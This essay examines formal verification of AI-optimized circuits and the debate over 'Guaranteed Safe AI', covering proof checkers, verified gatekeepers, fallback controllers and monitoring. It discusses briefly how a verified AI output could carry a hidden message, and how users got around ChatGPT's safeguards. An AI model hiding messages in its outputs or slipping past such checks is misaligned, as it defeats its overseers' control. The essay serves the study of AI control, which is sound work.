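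A circuit has finitely many possible inputs, so a machine could always settle whether two circuits are equivalent by trying them all. This is impractical for 2¹²⁸ input pairs, but it distinguishes circuits from programs in general. No set of rules can certify all the programs that never do harm and only those. Suppose one could. Take any harmless program P, and write a second program that runs P and does harm if P ever stops. The second program is safe exactly when P runs forever. Running P while searching for a certificate for the second program would therefore reveal whether P ever stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. Such limits don't prevent anyone from certifying particular programs, especially ones designed with a proof in mind.

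Memory is less of an obstacle than the list suggests. If an optimizer doesn't change the registers, a checker can treat their contents as extra inputs. Chang and colleagues used a checker that handles registers directly. The circuit's surroundings are a bigger obstacle, because an edit that is safe only for the values the rest of the chip sends needs a separate proof about those values.

An equivalence proof covers every input, so engineers can accept a circuit without understanding it or predicting how people will use it. The same proof holds whether an adder is used in a games console or a medical scanner. Systems that only sample inputs can also produce correct circuits, as TTT-RTL apparently did with its leading-zero unit, but someone had to read the code to be reasonably sure.

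Rejecting a wrong circuit wastes little because the circuit is still only a file and has harmed nobody. Yu and Ren ran their benchmarks and equivalence checks on 87 computers, and a full cycle took two to three hours. A rejected version of ABC therefore wasted at most a few hours and some language-model fees.

The fallback is usually the circuit that the optimizer started with. When an edit to ABC made results worse, Yu and Ren's system restored the earlier code for that part of the program. A fallback also lets engineers treat a timeout as a rejection. This helped Češka and colleagues, because one of their searches found much smaller circuits in an hour when the solver stopped sooner. *NoTB* had no reference circuit, so it had no fallback of this kind.

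A netlist doesn't change after it passes equivalence checking, so one proof covers every copy. Yu and Ren's system instead produces a synthesis tool, so each circuit the tool makes needs its own check.

The guarantee comes from the complete specification and a proof that covers every input. The checker can often fail to reach a verdict without causing harm, because little is lost by rejecting a circuit and a fallback is available.

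### Whether checking is easier than finding

Arguments for untrusted optimizers often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on proofs of AI safety, compare the task to looking for a needle in a haystack: recognizing the needle is the easy part. Complexity theory partly supports this. An equivalence check asks whether

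for all x, C(x) = R(x).

This is the coNP-complete problem described earlier. A search for a circuit with at most k gates asks whether

there is a C with at most k gates such that, for all x, C(x) = R(x).

Checking equivalence is only one part of searching for the smallest circuit. For formulas, in which each gate feeds only one other gate, David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved that the search problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that ask whether something exists that passes a test for all inputs. Most researchers believe that this class is larger than coNP, which contains equivalence checking. A method for finding the smallest circuit would also decide whether two circuits are equivalent, because the smallest version of their miter is the constant 0 exactly when they agree.

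But an optimizer only has to improve on the current circuit, not find the smallest one, and finding some correct circuit can be trivial. A short program can generate a 64-bit multiplier almost instantly, with 4,096 AND gates for the partial products, compressors placed by a fixed rule and a textbook adder. Checking such circuits can be much harder than building them, as the SAT solvers' failures on 16-bit multipliers showed.

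Multipliers are unusual in being harder to check than to build. The builder places each compressor so that the total stays the same, but the checker receives only a list of gates and has to identify the compressors from it. Giving the checker the builder's reasoning makes the check easier, as does finding a reference with the same structure, which is what ReVEAL does.

The comparison with the needle applies better to proofs than to circuits. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a proof checker for the formal language MetaMath that has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. That is a strong point in favour of certificates, but the proofs can be enormous, like the 365-gigabyte certificates from Konrad and Scholl's tool. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe,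 every proof system for propositional logic has some true statements without short proofs. Some equivalent circuits would then have no short proof of equivalence in any given system.

This suggests that an optimizer should supply a proof, or at least a record of its steps, along with each circuit. The search may then miss some good circuits because their proofs are too long.

### How much the search space contributes

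Another explanation is that many of these optimizers search only among correct circuits, so the equivalence check may be little more than a safeguard. PrefixRL, for example, moves from one legal prefix graph to another, and every legal graph describes a correct adder.

The optimizer needs a source of correct proposals, such as a restricted search space, training on correct examples or an existing circuit to modify. If it proposed functions at random, it would almost never find the right one, even with a perfect check. For example, an adder for two 2-bit numbers has four input bits and three output bits, so its truth table has 16 rows and 48 output bits. There are 2⁴⁸ possible tables of that size, about 280 trillion, and only one of them describes addition.

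Few papers report how often a check rejected a proposal, and Yu and Ren give no rejection rate either. Some experiments without the usual restrictions or training give an idea of the range:

| Optimizer | What it could propose | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixGPT after its first training stage, without its mask | sequences of adder nodes | almost none |
| Li and colleagues' transformer without a mask | circuits of AND and NAND gates | 1.7% on random circuits, 4.2% on benchmark pieces |
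| SATLUTION in an early trial without fixed rules | edits to the code of SAT solvers | 7 of 20 cycles |
| Wang and colleagues' version of circuit neural networks | any wiring between gates | 14 of 16 functions |
| Qwen3-8B on the leading-zero unit, without further training | any Verilog code | all 3,200 attempts |

The rows measure different things, and some failures were programs that crashed or didn't compile. Still, failures were rare when the optimizer had learned from many correct circuits of the same kind and common when it worked more freely.

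The rival explanation is largely right for adders and compressor trees, because the legality rules keep the search on correct designs and the equivalence check mainly guards against bugs in the code generator and the synthesis tool. It is wrong for language models that rewrite Verilog, because only the check separates correct edits from faulty ones.

A restricted search space also excludes some good circuits, such as the OptiMult component that RL-MUL could not represent. A reliable check lets engineers loosen such restrictions. In Yu and Ren's system, rules limit how the agents may change ABC's cost models and thresholds. Because the system checks equivalence after every edit, the planning agent may propose relaxing a rule that keeps blocking useful edits, within overall safety limits.

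### Earlier uses of the idea

A proof can cover a whole family of circuits, as the argument about legal prefix graphs does, or a single circuit, as an equivalence check does. Compiler researchers faced the same choice. They could prove a compiler correct once, as Xavier Leroy and colleagues did for the C compiler CompCert, or check its output after every run.

In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed the second approach and called it translation validation. Their example was a compiler from Signal, a language for control systems, to C. After each run, a separate program tried to prove that the C code did what the Signal program specified. Developers could then change the compiler without redoing a large proof. Equivalence checking after logic synthesis works the same way, with netlists in place of C code.

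George Necula developed proof-carrying code at about the same time. A supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys certain rules, for example that it never reads memory belonging to other programs. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the original applications of proof-carrying code concerned limited properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. A type-safe program can still compute the wrong answer, so type safety is a weaker guarantee than equivalence.

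A certifying algorithm returns evidence along with each answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 114 and 42 is 6, and adds that

3 × 114 − 8 × 42 = 6.

Anyone can confirm that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so none can be larger. The user can check the answer with two divisions and a line of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found it. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this principle for their software library LEDA in the 1990s, after one of its programs wrongly reported that a graph could not be drawn without crossing lines. LRAT and PAC certificates apply the same principle to circuits.

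### The case for proofs about AI outputs

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to give guarantees of this kind for AI systems whose failures could be dangerous. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the model, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that they don't. The AI system can remain a black box, as PrefixRL's network does.

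An adder can be verified without a world model because only its output matters. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that, without such a model, a verifier can only relate outputs to inputs, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs. A world model is therefore the main addition to the circuit arrangement when it is extended to systems whose effects matter.

The position paper ranks possible versions of each part on a scale. Verifiers run from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. A formal proof that only a program can check is at level 9, so a certified multiplier would rank very high. World models run from 0 to 5, and the top level needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. An equivalence proof comes close to this, since it holds no matter where the inputs come from. The researchers accept that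 such rigour is impossible for social phenomena.

They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A tester may also miss a fault that someone has deliberately hidden, including in a circuit.

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is very close to circuit optimization. A language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain security flaws. The original program serves as the reference, as in translation validation. However, if the C program has one of those flaws, an equivalent Rust program will have it too. Someone must therefore decide which behaviour to preserve before the specification is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that defining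 correctness is complicated in general.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, generating code and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They say AI may write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". They expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code instead of neural networks, so the accepted program would be as fixed as a circuit. Secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof.

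They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct for a finite machine and an exact model, because a proof could in principle go through every state. But a checker can fail to find a proof that exists, as happens in the many timeouts on correct multipliers. The argument also applies only to the model, which might leave out the physical effect that an attacker uses.

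### Objections and replies

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered two critiques the most substantive, one by Andrew Dickson in 2024 and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Neither critic objects to formal verification itself, and Hatfield-Dodds develops a widely used software-testing library.

Much of the dispute is about the physical world around the verified system. Dickson argues that a proof can only be about a simplified model of the world. In an example that Ammann quotes, engineers verified the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance, but this proved nothing about the landing and did not rule out a defective transistor. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches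 reality.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on that limit holds for any temperature below it. Such a cautious model allows for everything that could happen, along with some things that could not. The approximate multipliers described earlier rely on a similar idea, since their proofs establish a limit on the error without predicting its exact value. It is difficult to find limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful.

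Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an unreliable model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this guarantees only about 37% if ε is 0.001, but 99.9% if ε is 0.000001. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing ε, and there is no obvious way to prove its value for a complicated environment. The proof for an adder doesn't weaken with use in this way, as long as the hardware works.

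Critics also doubt that anyone can write a complete specification of safety. The sharpest disagreement is over machines that synthesize DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro write that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists know far too little to prove a sequence safe for humans, and estimates that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

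Two replies make the specification easier to meet. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her post, Omohundro says the machine would only check sequences against a list approved by, for instance, a biosafety board. Such a list is complete, short and easy to check. But the board then makes the biological judgement, and the proof shows only that the machine obeys the list, which could be valuable but is much less than a proof that the DNA is harmless.

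Rejecting a good adder is less serious than rejecting a useful therapy, which could harm patients, because the designer can use a slightly larger adder instead.

A fallback is harder to guarantee for a system that is already acting. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They propose a trustworthy backup system that takes over when observations contradict the world model. Ammann describes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier looks at least two steps ahead and confirms that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If not, the cautious controller takes over at the next step. The proof only has to cover a short period, which partly answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would not last. But the verifier has to finish in time, whereas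 a circuit designer can keep using the old adder while a check runs overnight.

Such monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can detect signs that the model is wrong. Chip designers check timing and temperature separately for a similar reason. One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, calls such monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in saying that it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

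Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model has far too many parameters for current verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees would cover the system's outputs, not the network. Each new output would then need its own proof, just as each circuit from an evolved synthesis tool does.

Replacing the network with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would avoid this. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. As an example of the difficulty, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one their brain uses to recognize their mother.

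A verified output can also contain a hidden message. PrefixRL chooses a 32-bit adder from at most 2⁴⁶⁵ graphs, so its choice could in principle encode up to 465 bits. This hardly matters for an adder, because every legal graph gives the same sums and the message could be read only from the timing, power use or layout. A hidden message matters more in a plan or text that people will read. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline to answer. Few practical problems have a single correct solution, and circuit optimization is not one of them, so she also suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

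Ammann accepts that the approach has limits. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The same commenter complains that supporters use such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. The complaint seems fair for the stronger claims in *Provably safe systems*, but less so for Ammann's position, which is only that the approach deserves serious investment.

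Finding proofs is now less of an obstacle than building world models. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform automated theorem proving, and by 2026 Philipp's agents could write LRAT checkers and prove them correct. *The Singapore Consensus* lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research priorities but notes that models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

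The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed the direction of its programme in this field. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme and broadened another. The broadened part had concentrated on controlling physical systems and now also covers software and hardware verification, where specifications are easier to complete and the surroundings matter less.
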